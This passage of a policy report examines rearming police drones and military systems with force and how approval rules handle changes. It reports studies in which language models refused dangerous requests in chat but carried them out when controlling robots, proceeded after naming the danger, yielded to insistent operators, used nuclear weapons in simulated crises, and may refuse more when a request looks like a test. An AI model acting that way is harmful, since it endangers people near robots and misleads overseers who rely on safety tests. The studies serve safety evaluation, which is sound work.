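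Cities mostly rely on policies to keep police drones unarmed. Nashville's existing rules ban weapons on them, according to the Nashville Banner's *Nashville review board hears report on MNPD drone program amid privacy concerns* (July 2026). St. Louis also has a ban, according to KBIA's *St. Louis police first responder drones expected to fly by Friday* (2026).

| Place | Machines | What the rule prohibits | Kind of rule |
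|---|---|---|---|
| North Dakota | Drones | Lethal weapons | State law |
| Minnesota | Drones | Weapons | State law |
| Virginia | Drones | Weapons | State law |
| San Francisco | Ground robots | Deadly force | City policy |
| Nashville | Drones | Weapons | City policy |
| St. Louis | Drones | Weapons | Police board policy |
| New Orleans | Drones | Weapons and hazardous materials | Police manual |

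None of the drone bans in the table would have stopped the Dallas police, because they used a ground robot. San Francisco's rule would have, but it doesn't prohibit a robot with pepper spray. EFF wants laws that forbid using drones or robots to cause any bodily harm, and it wants cities not to buy weaponised models. Legislators would need to draft such a broad law carefully if they wanted to keep uses like the one in Sacramento, where a drone took hold of the knife with a magnet and left the man unhurt.

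## Why earlier safety evidence stops applying once force is added

Suppose a city fitted Tasers to first-responder drones that had flown thousands of missions without hurting anyone. That record would still help predict how often a drone hits a power line, but it would show much less about how often one would shock the wrong person, because the unarmed drones could not shock anyone. Officials would probably cite the earlier missions as proof that the armed drones were safe.

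### The same error rate with worse errors

Adding a weapon to an AI system makes each mistake more harmful, even if mistakes don't become more common. Suppose cameras scan 10,000 people entering a festival, 10 of whom are gunmen. The software catches 95% of gunmen and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else. On average it flags 9.5 gunmen and about 100 harmless people, so only about 9% of its alarms are correct.

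If an alarm only alerts an officer, she can look at the picture and see that the "gun" is an umbrella. At three minutes each, about 100 false alarms take up five hours of police time, which most cities would gladly spend to find nine or ten gunmen. If the alarm fires a Taser instead, the system shocks about 100 innocent people. A test report that gave the 1% error rate would still be accurate, but that rate, though acceptable for sending alerts, is too high for firing a weapon.

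The city could require an officer to confirm each alarm before the Taser fires. The benefit depends on how many false alarms she stops.

| Who decides to fire | Gunmen shocked | Innocent people shocked | Share of shocks that hit a gunman |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software alone | 9.5 | 100 | 9% |
| Officer who stops 50% of false alarms | 9.5 | 50 | 16% |
| Officer who stops 90% of false alarms | 9.5 | 10 | 49% |

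These figures assume that the officer never cancels a correct alarm. With the same cameras and software, a careless officer lets the Taser hit 40 more innocent people than a careful one does. Tests of the software can't show which kind of officer the city will have.

Any city should also expect far fewer than ten gunmen in one crowd. On a normal day there are none, so every alarm is false, and even the careful officer lets the Taser hit ten innocent people.

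Engineers could make the software less sensitive by raising the score above which it typically flags a person. A low threshold makes sense for alerts, because a false alarm does much less harm than a missed gunman. A higher threshold would suit a weapon better, but the software would miss more gunmen, and the figures of 95% and 1% would no longer apply. Even if it still caught 95% of gunmen, its false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.1% before half its alarms were correct.

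Hacking becomes more dangerous too, since someone who hijacks an armed machine can use it to injure people.

### Situations missing from the tests

Developers commonly split their data at random, train the software on one part and test it on the other, as Colijn and Podar describe. If the data are pictures, the test pictures therefore come from the same places, seasons and cameras as the training pictures. A high score shows that the software can handle similar pictures, but not that it can handle pictures from a different town.

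Engineers call software brittle if it works very well within certain bounds and fails outside them. In *AI and International Security*, a report for the UN's disarmament research institute, Puscas gives the example of a program that learned from thousands of pictures of ships but still misses a ship in unusual weather. She also imagines a surveillance drone that learned to navigate from its own footage and from simulated flights. Over a confusing landscape of lakes, mountains and villages, its vision system fails and it strays across a tense border. The neighbouring country might take even an unarmed drone for an attack, and would have more reason to if the drone carried missiles.

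Arming a robot can also change how people around it behave, even if it stays on the same street. People who ignored a camera robot for a year may run from one with a gun, throw things at it or put their hands up. The year's recordings will contain little of this behaviour, and software that treats running as suspicious could then respond to people who are running because they fear the robot.

Some mistakes matter only when the machine can act on them. Simmons-Edler and colleagues warn that an AI weapon patrolling a border could mistake warning shots for an attack and fire back. A robot with only cameras could make the same mistake, but it would produce a wrong report that an officer might correct.

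Software can also pass its tests by relying on a coincidence. Puscas suggests that an unmanned ground vehicle might learn to associate trees with warehouses because the two often appear together. This may cause no trouble while the vehicle only watches and drives, but targeting software that learned to associate pickup trucks with fighters in the same way could cause the death of a farmer who drives one.

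The safety evidence may be out of date even before anyone adds a weapon. Colijn and Podar point out that armies change their uniforms and lawmakers change their definitions, so old test data gradually stop representing the people a system will encounter. A camera robot in service for five years may have a long record but outdated tests.

### Operators who trust the machine too much

In the festival example, the number of innocent people shocked depended on how carefully an officer checked the alarms. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, studied how readily people accept a machine's advice on a similar task. They asked about 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia, to judge whether a pictured aircraft belonged to their own military or an enemy.

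Each person did five practice rounds with feedback, then judged ten aircraft, with seven or ten seconds for each. The pictures hid some or all of the aircraft's identifying features. In most rounds the person then received advice and could change their answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the advice came from a human analyst or an AI algorithm, whether it was correct, and whether the adviser had undergone "extensive testing and training" or was still in training.

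People changed their answers in 23% of the rounds with advice. When the advice came from AI, the estimated chance of a change was 19% for people least familiar with AI, 29% for those moderately familiar, and 22% for the most familiar. Horowitz and Kahn think a little knowledge makes people overconfident about AI, while those who know more understand its limits. With AI advice, people who had got every practice round wrong changed their answers more than 25% of the time, compared with 18% for those with perfect practice scores.

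People followed a well-trained human analyst most often. When the adviser was still in training, though, they were more willing to follow an AI than a human.

Some of the advice was right, so changing an answer was not always a mistake. The percentages measure how much people relied on the advice, and only part of that reliance was excessive. The participants were also members of the public looking at a screen, with nobody's life at stake. Horowitz and Kahn defend using the public by arguing that fairly junior personnel would do the task in real life and that there is no reason to expect them to differ from the public. But none of the participants had worked with the same system for a year and seen it succeed almost every day, as the operators of a newly armed drone might have.

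People may get worse at checking a system after it has worked reliably for a long time. Puscas notes that when such a system fails, operators may react wrongly or too late. She cites research on the Patriot, an American air-defence missile system. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot units shot down a British Tornado and an American F/A-18 in two friendly-fire accidents, killing three airmen.

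Horowitz and Kahn attribute the accidents partly to failures in Patriot's automated tracking and in its equipment for telling friendly aircraft from enemy ones. Human failures also contributed, and crews usually defaulted to the automated settings. The crews knew they were operating a weapon, so the accidents show that knowing a machine can kill is not enough to make people check it properly, though they don't show what happens when an army arms a machine after deploying it.

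A camera drone's good record could make the armed version more dangerous. Officers who have seen the drone identify cars correctly for a year have reason to trust it with that task, but they may also trust it to identify who is holding a gun. A supervisor could test for this by slipping known false alarms into the officers' work and counting how many they confirm.

### Language models in control of robots

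People can give a general-purpose AI model a new job without retraining it. Companies test most models mainly as chatbots, but a model that refuses a dangerous request in conversation may not refuse it when it controls a machine.

*LLM-Driven Robots Risk Enacting Discrimination, Violence, and Unlawful Actions* (Azeem, Hundt and colleagues, 2024) describes an early study in which four chatbots from December 2023 rated whether tasks for a robot were acceptable and whether they were feasible. Of 31 harmful tasks, Microsoft's Copilot accepted one, Google's Gemini three, ChatGPT eight and HuggingChat ten. All four accepted a task that involved taking away a disabled person's mobility aid.

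Three of the four models also rated it feasible for a robot to direct criminals into a separate line at the entrance to a secure building. Nobody can identify criminals by looking at them, so a robot that tried would probably rely on stereotypes. In another part of the study, the researchers had Mistral 7B, a small model, complete a security patrol officer's judgement of various people. It was more likely to give a high-risk rating to Black, Arab and Muslim people than to British or Japanese people.

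The researchers ran each version of the task list only once, and no robot moved. Companies have since replaced all of these models, so the results are mainly of historical interest. The researchers also didn't make the same requests in an ordinary chat, so the study couldn't show whether control of a robot had changed the models' behaviour.

*Refuses in Chat, Complies with Arms* (Sun, Leet and colleagues, 2026) compared how often seven recent models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, refused dangerous requests in text and when controlling a robot. The five requests included putting a can of compressed air on a burner, pouring bleach and ammonia into one cup, and stabbing a doll. The models refused 73% of the time when a user asked for instructions in text, but only 18 to 25% of the time when they controlled a simulated robot, depending on the type of control. On a physical robot,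 six of the models refused in 18% of 612 trials in which they directed the gripper's position. One of them, GPT-5.6 Sol, had refused every text request but never refused in its trials on the physical robot.

The models sometimes failed to recognise an object, but that explains only part of this, because giving them a list of what was on the table didn't solve the problem. When they had such a list and only had to write a plan for the robot, they refused the burner request in 51 of 70 samples. With the same list and control of the simulated gripper, they never refused it. In the 174 trials on the real robot where models complied with the burner request, no model mentioned pressure, fire or an explosion, although the same models cited these dangers in text.

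Controlling a robot didn't always make models less cautious. Two Claude models agreed to every text request from users for instructions on stabbing a doll, yet when models controlled a robot gripper, they refused to stab the doll more often than they refused any other request. *Inspect Robots* (2026) reports that four of six models refused to mutilate a human-shaped object in most trials. It also reports that models are quickly getting better at controlling robots, so a model that now fails at a harmful task because it controls the robot poorly may soon succeed.

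*SayDo* (Alt, 2026) tested six models on tasks in which the instruction was innocent but the scene made it dangerous to follow. In one, a family member asks the robot to clear a knife off a board, but the only free space is a child's toy box. Across all tasks, models chose the dangerous action in 14% of cases when they answered a question about an imagined robot, and in 47% when they controlled a simulated arm.

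This increase came entirely from the three open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. One of them, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, went from a rate of 2% to 80%. Alt found no measurable increase for the three closed models, which their developers keep on their own servers. In 73% of the unsafe episodes, the model had pointed out the danger before going ahead. Models also gave way to an insistent operator about twice as often when they controlled a robot as they did in chat. This would be a serious weakness in a police robot that was supposed to restrain an angry officer by refusing orders.

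The two studies, which both tested GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol, partly conflict. Sun and colleagues found that every model refused less when it controlled a robot, but in Alt's tests the GPT models stayed at or below 10% unsafe actions throughout. The tasks differed, and Alt's robots could speak to the operator, which may have made it easier to decline. Neither study establishes the cause. A police department therefore can't use a model's behaviour in chat to predict what it will do in a robot, and has to test that model in that robot.

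The format of the answer may be part of the explanation. *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026) tested 72 models on 270 harmful instructions for a simulated medical robot, and on average they complied with 54.4%. The paper notes that robots need commands in a fixed format, and that models tend to refuse less when they have to use one. In Alt's study, the rate for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash also rose sharply when it first had to answer in commands, but the change across all six models was too small to distinguish from chance. An armed drone's software would probably require this kind of output, such as a target number and the word "fire".

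None of these robots carried a police weapon or had to judge a suspect. Sun and colleagues used only one wording for each request and few trials for each model. They also warn that models may refuse more often when a request looks like a test, so refusal rates in real use could be even lower.

### Language models in simulated nuclear crises

*AI Arms and Influence* (2026) tested models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI in simulated nuclear crises, where they chose moves ranging from mild signals to all-out nuclear war. All of them made nuclear threats. Claude used tactical nuclear weapons, which are meant for the battlefield, in 86% of its games and threatened strategic nuclear attack in 64%, but it never started an all-out war.

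Only Gemini deliberately chose all-out war. GPT-5.2 reached it twice by accident, because the simulation sometimes escalated a player's move at random. It had chosen a final nuclear warning in one case and an expanded nuclear campaign in the other.

AI companies train their models to refuse to help people build nuclear weapons. Testing that refusal doesn't show whether a model would use a nuclear weapon when its role gives it one and the rules list using it as an option. In both the games and the robot studies, a new role gave the models choices that ordinary safety tests don't cover.

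The percentages don't predict what would happen in a real headquarters. Nobody dies in a simulation, and a model may treat a nuclear strike as a move in a game. The designers also decided which moves were available and how the opponent could respond, and companies have released newer models since. The differences between the models are more informative, because they show that an army that has tested one company's model can't assume another would stop at the same point. Replacing the model inside an existing system should therefore count as a major change.

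### Reassessing a system when its job changes

Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) propose a way to catch such changes in *The Loss of Control Playbook*, a report from the AI safety organization Apollo Research. Researchers don't yet agree on which abilities would let an AI system escape human control, or how strong they would have to be. The playbook therefore advises officials to look outside the model, at its deployment context, affordances and permissions.

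A system's deployment context is where it is used and what it does there. An army might use one model to transcribe old documents for its archive and another to help choose targets, but only the targeting model is in a high-stakes context. A system's affordances, or access, are the tools and connections through which it can affect the world, and its permissions are its authority to use them.

For each affordance, officials should ask whether the task requires it and what else the system could do with it. They should grant only the permissions the task needs and consider how a failure could spread to connected systems. Stix and colleagues want these assessments repeated at set intervals and "whenever the risk profile changes". They would reject some uses, such as direct control of nuclear weapons, whatever the benefits.

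Under this method, adding a Taser to a police drone changes its affordances, and an order allowing officers to use the Taser changes its permissions. If an army sends a drone approved for open fields into a town, only the context changes, but that is enough to require a new assessment. The method would also catch a less noticeable change, such as an administrator connecting a language model to a targeting program, provided she knows that a new connection counts as a change.

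A department that uses only the three questions as a checklist could miss the effect of a software update, which might make a drone much better at finding people while its job, equipment and orders stay the same. Stix and colleagues' phrase about the risk profile is broad enough to cover this, but the department should also add updates and replacement models to its checklist.

Stix and colleagues wrote the playbook for much larger disasters, and one wrongful shooting would fall below their threshold for a loss of control. The questions apply equally well on a smaller scale. Officials can use them to decide when to reassess a system, but not to decide how much testing is enough. Stix and colleagues also concede that tight limits make a system less useful, and they expect growing economic and strategic pressure to loosen those limits.

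### When earlier evidence still counts

Engineers can fairly reply that nobody should have to gather all the safety evidence again after every change. If owners add a gun to a robot that has driven safely for a year, that record is still evidence about its brakes.

Earlier safety evidence still applies when the part it covers has not changed, the conditions are similar, and the test measured something that still matters. If a robot is fitted with a light gun, its earlier driving record meets these requirements. A heavy gun could make the robot tip over on a slope, and recoil could knock its camera out of line, so engineers would need to test the old and new parts together.

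The robot experiments partly support this reply. Sun and colleagues found refusal rates of 19% in simulation and 18% on the physical robot when models directed the gripper's position. The rates were less close when models controlled the angles of the robot's joints, at 31% in simulation and 41% on the robot. Both simulations predicted the physical robot's refusal rates far better than the text tests did, probably because the model was doing nearly the same job.

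Before arming a drone, a police department could run its new software with the weapon disconnected. For several months, the software would record each time it would have fired, and officers would check whether it was right. This would measure false alarms on real streets, where gunmen are very rare, without hurting anyone. It would not show how people react to an armed drone, how carefully officers confirm a real shot, or whether the drone stops on command.

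If software makes 1,000 decisions without a wrongful shot, testers can be 95% confident only that its true error rate is below about 3 in 1,000. In general, the upper limit is about three divided by the number of decisions, as long as the decisions are independent and typical of what the software will face. To show with the same confidence that the rate is below 1 in 10,000, testers would need about 30,000 decisions without an error. Decisions the software made with the weapon disconnected would count towards that total.

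Small steps can also add up to a large decline in safety. Suppose a department accepts any update to a drone's software that increases false alarms by no more than 10% over the previous version. After ten updates, the drone could produce about 2.6 times as many false alarms as it did at first, even though every update passed. The department can prevent this by holding every version to a fixed limit on false alarms.

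## When an altered system must be reviewed again

Engineers can use a fixed limit on false alarms to judge whether a new version of a drone's software is good enough, but officials need a different test to decide whether to reopen their approval of the old version. They can't repeat a full legal and safety review after every bug fix, so they have to separate small changes from material ones, meaning changes large enough that the earlier approval no longer covers the system. The main rules set different thresholds for a material change, and most apply to armies or to police but not both.

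### Article 36 and software updates

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, a 1977 treaty, requires member states to review any "new weapon, means or method of warfare" that they develop, buy or adopt. They must determine whether international law would forbid its use in some or all circumstances. Each state organises its own reviews and need not publish the results. The United States never ratified the protocol, but it reviews the legality of its weapons under its own policy.

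An article for arms manufacturers by Pump Court Chambers, a group of English barristers, lists the questions reviewers ask about a weapon. They check whether any treaty or customary rule prohibits or restricts it, and whether its normal use would cause unnecessary suffering. They also ask whether it is indiscriminate by nature, whether it would do widespread, long-term and severe damage to the environment, and whether foreseeable changes in the law might affect it. Approval can come with conditions. For example, lawyers might approve a drone for attacking vehicles in open country but not in towns.

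The software in a drone may change every few weeks after lawyers review it, whereas a rifle usually stays the same. The legal question is whether the updated drone is "new". According to Pump Court Chambers, a system can become new if an update changes how it selects or engages targets, or if it is used in a different environment or against a different class of target. How much change this takes is unsettled. The article advertises its author's services, so the author has a commercial reason to stress the uncertainty, but the treaty does not set a threshold.

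A sensible rule is to review a system again if a change could alter any answer the reviewers gave before. A longer-lasting battery probably couldn't, but new software for picking targets could, because it affects whether the weapon can tell soldiers from civilians. Engineers often can't judge this from a description of an update. For example, retraining a neural network to track trucks better in fog may also make it more likely to lock on to an ambulance, and only testing would reveal this. Some testing therefore has to come before the decision about whether to hold a review.

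Pump Court Chambers advises developers to record exactly what changed in each release, build systems that log what they do and why, and supply test results with every update. Government lawyers could then check an update quickly instead of repeating the whole review. That should make states more willing to review a system again when they are in doubt.

### The Pentagon's senior review

The U.S. Department of Defense's *Directive 3000.09* (2023) requires three senior officials to approve an autonomous weapon before it enters formal development: the under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. The weapon needs a second approval before the military fields it, with the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment replacing the under secretary for research and engineering.

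At the development stage, the officials check that the weapon is designed to complete its attacks within the time and area its commander intended, or to stop or ask an operator for input if it can't. They also look at the risks to people and things that aren't targets, the plans for testing, and a preliminary legal review. Before fielding, they check that tests have shown the weapon to be reliable under realistic conditions, that operators have adequate training, and that engineers can reprogram it quickly if it misbehaves. Someone must also monitor for changes in how and where the military uses it.

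The directive requires the senior review when engineers turn an existing non-autonomous weapon into an autonomous one, just as it does for any new design. A modified version of an approved autonomous weapon needs another review if its algorithms, missions, operating environments, targets or expected enemy countermeasures "substantially differ" from those of the original, so that it falls outside the scope of the approval.

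This second rule covers most of the ways a weapon can change after deployment, including being given a new mission with no change to the machine. Under the rule, the modified weapon is compared with the version that officials approved rather than with the previous update, so a series of small updates should count together. The directive doesn't define "substantially", which weakens the rule.

A separate duty to retest applies to semi-autonomous weapons as well. After a weapon's first round of operational testing, any further change must undergo appropriate tests to ensure that it hasn't weakened critical safety features. Testers look for new "operating states", roughly the modes a machine can be in, such as searching, tracking or attacking. Each new state needs its own tests. A change in how the machine moves between states may require a retest of the whole weapon. An example would be an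 update that let a drone go from tracking to attacking without a pilot's confirmation.

Since 8 September 2026, the Pentagon has also required a person to review and approve any AI-generated change to safety-critical software, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development*. Developers must also keep a record of the models they used.

### Exemptions and waivers

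Most weapons don't need the senior officials' review. The directive exempts semi-autonomous weapons unless they have a mode in which the military intends them to act autonomously. It also exempts some weapons that select targets under an operator's supervision, if they target equipment rather than people. These include systems that defend bases or crewed ships against attacks too fast or too numerous for people to handle, and weapons that protect uncrewed vehicles. Autonomous weapons that use non-lethal, non-physical force, such as jamming, against equipment are exempt too.

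The exemption for protecting uncrewed vehicles was new in 2023. Zachary Kallenborn, a policy researcher, told Breaking Defense that its scope depends heavily on what "defending" means. His example was a robot dog that carries supplies and has an autonomous cannon to protect itself. If it wandered near enemy tanks, it could fight them without senior approval because tanks count as equipment, even with people inside.

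In cases of urgent military need, the deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review. Section 1061 of the *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026* requires the Pentagon to notify the defence committees in Congress within 30 days of any waiver, with its reasons, a description of the weapon and the expected duration. Committee members can then object, but the weapon may already be in use.

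It isn't clear how often the military has used the review. A Pentagon spokesperson told Breaking Defense in 2019 that no weapon had yet needed it. When campaigners asked in 2023, the department declined to discuss particular weapons. The exemptions may explain much of this. The early stage of many projects may too, because the directive doesn't count tests, exercises or experiments as fielding. Just Security found no report that the United States had authorised an offensive, fully autonomous weapon, but also no official statement ruling it out.

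### The overdue rewrite

On 5 June 2026, President Trump signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which gave the Pentagon 90 days to update Directive 3000.09 and required it to review the directive every year after that. The update has to fit the memorandum's wider policy, which calls for "eliminating unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment" but also for rigorous testing and for AI systems that are reliable and controllable.

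The deadline passed on 3 September, and the Pentagon has not published a new version. The memorandum also provides for a classified annex, so outsiders may never see everything that changes.

Ruben Gallego, a Democratic senator and former Marine, objected a week after the memorandum in a letter to the defense secretary, Pete Hegseth. Gallego (2026) warned that weaker safeguards could lead to friendly fire and civilian deaths. He also argued that if an autonomous weapon killed civilians in an allied country, its government might restrict American bases or flights. An enemy could therefore try to trick a hastily fielded weapon into causing such an incident.

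Gallego asked for answers by 26 June on what would prevent friendly fire, whether allies knew about autonomous weapons on their territory, and which staff were working to reduce civilian harm. His letter doesn't show that the rewrite will weaken the review, because he had no draft to criticise. A careful rewrite could close gaps, for example by defining "substantially". But 90 days is a short time to work out how new rules would affect hundreds of projects.

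### The counter-drone memo

The clearest recent example of a rule about material change is in a memo that Hegseth signed on 28 September 2026. It covers only counter-drone systems, which detect, jam, capture or shoot down unwelcome drones over military bases and other sites. According to the department's announcement, reprinted in The St Kitts Nevis Observer as *Department of War Accelerates Counter-UAS Employment to Defend American Airspace Sovereignty*, the armed services may not repeat a weapons safety review for the same system, configuration and use "unless a material change creates a new risk". Lawyers should generally finish their reviews within ten days of receiving the information they need.

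According to ExecutiveGov, the memo also requires approvers to draw on test results and clearances from other services, and to issue temporary or conditional approvals when tests point to low or manageable risk. An official who refuses a request must sign an explanation and send it to the counter-drone task force. If an official hasn't acted after 30 days, the requester must notify Hegseth's office.

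Reusing another service's review makes sense when nothing has changed. If the Army has tested a jammer thoroughly, the Air Force learns little by repeating the tests on the same jammer for the same job. But a software update arguably changes the configuration, and if it does, the ban on repeating reviews wouldn't apply.

The announcement doesn't define "material change", and a change must also create a new risk before it justifies another review. This can leave officials unable to decide whether a review is justified, because a safety review is one of the main ways to find out whether a change has created a risk. They would need a shorter check first, with someone other than the requester deciding whether the change is material. The memo also encourages approval by requiring a signed explanation for a refusal.

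Hegseth issued a corrected version of the counter-drone guidance on 5 November. *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the new version tells officials to record delays and refusals as a "risk of inaction". The new version also sends completed legal reviews through the task force's own legal adviser instead of the deputy general counsel named in the first version. The task force's job is to get counter-drone systems into use, so its lawyer may feel more pressure to move quickly, although the reviews still go on to the department's general counsel.

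Civil aviation officials provide a partial check. Under an agreement between five federal departments announced on 9 November, the Federal Aviation Administration takes part in safety risk assessments of proposed counter-drone systems and can restrict airspace if it finds a danger, according to Airforce Technology's *US agencies form ‘whole-of-government’ pact to counter drone threats*. The agency specializes in aircraft, so it is more likely to notice that a laser could endanger an airliner than to notice that targeting software makes mistakes about people.

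### The Senate committee's draft

The Pentagon can rewrite Directive 3000.09 without a vote because it is policy, not law. The Senate Armed Services Committee wants to put much of the directive into law through the annual defence bill for fiscal year 2027. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), the committee's draft would keep the existing review process and add technical requirements. Operators would have to be able to supervise a weapon, intervene, end its attack and take manual control. The weapon would also have to record the data and logic it used to select targets.

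The draft would create a repository of incidents, including failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. If reports of near misses rose after a system was updated, officials would have a reason to reopen its approval, even if everyone had thought the update was minor. Aviation regulators have used incident reports in a similar way for decades.

In its draft, the committee urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of autonomous weapons, but it would forbid AI from deciding to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. The draft relies heavily on the Pentagon's operational testing office to check that weapons work as expected, but the Pentagon's budget request would cut that office's funding by two-thirds.

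The committee finished the draft on 10 June, but it had not become law by early October. At that time, The National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* described another provision in the draft, for a new robotics command, as "Senate-only" and said it was uncertain whether the final act would include it. The rules on autonomy face the same negotiations with the House of Representatives, which can drop or rewrite them.

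### Police systems under the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, excludes AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whoever makes or operates them. If an army hands a surveillance drone to the police, the Act can apply from then on.

The Act puts its heaviest duties on systems it classes as high-risk. For police, these include lie detectors and software that judges the reliability of evidence or estimates someone's risk of offending. Remote biometric identification, which compares people's faces or other bodily features with a database from a distance, is also high-risk. The Act is an odd fit for the use of force because its list of police uses doesn't mention weapons. Fitting a Taser to a robot doesn't in itself put the robot on that list.

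A high-risk system needs a conformity assessment, a check that it meets the Act's requirements on matters such as accuracy, record-keeping and human oversight. The provider, usually the company that supplies the system, often does the assessment itself. A "substantial modification" requires a new assessment. This is a change after the system goes on sale or into service that the provider didn't plan for in the original assessment, and that either affects whether the system meets the requirements or alters its intended purpose.

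If a system keeps learning after it enters service, the provider can describe the expected changes in the original assessment, and those changes then don't count as substantial modifications. The provider can improve the system within those limits without a new assessment each time. This makes the original assessment more important, because assessors have to judge a range of possible future versions.

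Changing a system's purpose can shift legal responsibility to the police. If a police force buys software to count people in a crowd, then adapts it to identify suspects by their faces, it has turned an ordinary system into a high-risk one. The force then takes on the provider's duties, including the conformity assessment. It can't simply rely on the vendor's paperwork, because that covered only counting.

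Most of these duties don't apply yet. A 2026 amendment postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses, including policing, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that already have their own safety laws (The National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, July 2026). The Act's ban on most live facial recognition by police in public places has applied since February 2025, with exceptions for cases such as finding a kidnapped child or preventing an imminent terrorist attack.

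American police have no equivalent national rule. California's AB 481, which led San Francisco to debate its robots, requires police to get approval from an elected body before they use existing military-style equipment, including drones, for a purpose or in a manner that the body hasn't approved. The law gives the public a say, but it doesn't require anyone to test the equipment again.

### Two years to draft international rules

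Governments at a UN arms conference in Geneva agreed on 21 November 2026 to start developing international rules for autonomous weapons, after 13 years of discussion. Experts have two years to draft a text, according to The Science Diplomat's *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (November 2026). The governments haven't decided whether the rules will be legally binding. The United States had proposed a five-year path to a non-binding agreement, and Russia has also resisted binding rules.

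The November decision is a real but modest step, and it doesn't oblige an army to review a drone again after altering it. The UN had announced in 2023 that it wanted a binding ban on fully autonomous weapons by 2026, as Just Security notes, and disagreement over definitions was one reason that didn't happen. The negotiators could still make a large difference to later additions if they cover weapons that become autonomous through an update, because rules that covered only weapons that were autonomous when they left the factory would be easy to avoid.

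### One update under each set of rules

Suppose an army already uses a drone that attacks vehicles an operator has selected, and a software update lets it recognise people. In the milder version of the update, the software only outlines people on the screen, and the operator decides whether to attack. In the stronger version, the drone can also choose and attack people by itself.

| Rules | Software outlines people for the operator | Software selects and attacks people |
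|---|---|---|
| Article 36 | New legal review arguable | New legal review very likely |
| Directive 3000.09 | Retesting and legal review, but no senior review | Senior review before development and before fielding, unless waived |
| Counter-drone memo | Doesn't apply to this drone | Doesn't apply to this drone |
| Senate committee's draft | Supervision, a way to stop the attack, and target records | The same, plus a senior review required by law |
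| EU AI Act | Excluded as military | Excluded as military |
| UN talks | No rules yet | No rules yet |

Under Article 36, the stronger version changes both the class of target and who chooses it. A tank has a distinctive shape, but a soldier and a farmer look much alike, so an earlier finding that the drone could distinguish military vehicles is weak evidence that it can tell soldiers from civilians. With the milder version, a state could argue that the operator still makes that distinction. This argument is better if operators were already using the drone against people and the lawyers had approved that use.

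The directive expressly lets a semi-autonomous weapon point out possible targets to its operator, so the milder version doesn't need the senior review. The stronger version needs both approvals because it turns a non-autonomous weapon into an autonomous one. Adding a supervisor who could stop the attack wouldn't exempt it, because the exemptions for supervised weapons cover only attacks on equipment.

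An army could also install the stronger software and order its units not to use the autonomous mode. The exemption for semi-autonomous weapons depends on how the military *intends* to use them, so the army could argue that the software needed no senior review before being installed on every drone. The directive forbids commanders to switch to the autonomous mode without approval, but that review would come after the whole fleet had the function, and a commander under pressure could turn it on in minutes.

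If the drone were an unarmed scout, the directive wouldn't apply to the update. If soldiers later attached a grenade, the directive would apply, but the drone still wouldn't need senior review as long as a person selected every target. The counter-drone memo would matter if the drone were an interceptor built to ram other drones. Teaching it to recognise people, perhaps so it could avoid crashing into them, would change its configuration, and officials would have to decide whether the change was material. An update meant to make the interceptor safer might deserve quick approval, but someone would still have to check that it didn't make the drone miss its targets or swerve into a building.

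For a European police force with an unarmed drone, the result depends on whether "recognise" means detecting a person or identifying one. Software that finds a human shape in a forest, such as a missing hiker, probably isn't high-risk under the AI Act. Matching faces against a database is high-risk, and doing it live over a public street is already mostly illegal. In an American city, none of the rules in the table would apply to a police drone. State law or the city's own policy might apply, but in many places a police chief could install the update without asking anyone.

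### Fast approval or a fresh review

One argument for approving weapons quickly is that delay leaves people unprotected. Vincent (2026) reported in *Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military’s counter-drone pursuits* that Hegseth's task force regards administrative delay as a risk in itself. This view is right but incomplete. Soldiers may die if a base has no working defence because an office hasn't processed a form, and an official who counts only the risks of approval will decide badly.

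Delays in review do more harm when the change is to software. If an enemy changes its jamming every six weeks and a review takes twelve, each update will be two changes out of date when it reaches the troops. A ten-day review would leave more than four weeks in which the update still worked, minus the time engineers need to test it before the review. Slow reviews can also be unsafe. If engineers discover that a drone mistakes ambulances for trucks, the faulty version stays in use while reviewers check the correction.

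The arguments for a fresh review are that old evidence may not cover the new danger and that an update can spread a mistake through a whole fleet at once. Temporary approval works well for a radio or a camera, but it is much less reassuring for a weapon because officials can't undo a death by withdrawing the approval. Gallego adds that one serious accident could restrict an army's freedom to operate more than a few weeks' delay would have.

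These arguments mostly concern different updates. Faster approval is easiest to defend when the system, its configuration and its job are the same, or when an update corrects a known fault and tests confirm the fix. The case for a fresh review is strongest when an update adds people to the list of targets or removes a human decision. Officials could name the changes that require a fresh review in the original approval, as they could for the Kolibri drone's confirmation step, and agree in advance which tests would be enough for other updates. Pilots would then get a better tracking algorithm within days, while person-recognition would have to wait for a review.

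This arrangement would depend on someone noticing when a system or its use had changed. In October 2026 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, published a survey of officials from ten of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. Officials from three of the ten didn't know whether anyone would continuously monitor their systems after deployment, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). Some of the projects were at an early stage, which may partly explain why the officials didn't know.

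Reviews take long partly because few people are available to do them. The Pentagon division that helps staff apply its guidelines on responsible AI had filled only three of its ten approved posts by February, and the Pentagon told the auditors it was unlikely to fill the rest. Hiring more testers and lawyers would shorten the wait without lowering the standard.

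## Who has the authority to withdraw the power

A review may find that a drone's new software is unsafe, but the drone can keep using force until someone with the authority to withdraw that power does so. That could be the police force or army operating the drone, the elected government above it, a court, the vendor, or a supplier in another country. In 2026 the Pentagon and Anthropic, the company that makes the AI model Claude, fought two lawsuits that were largely about how much say a vendor should have.

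### Operators, governments, courts and vendors

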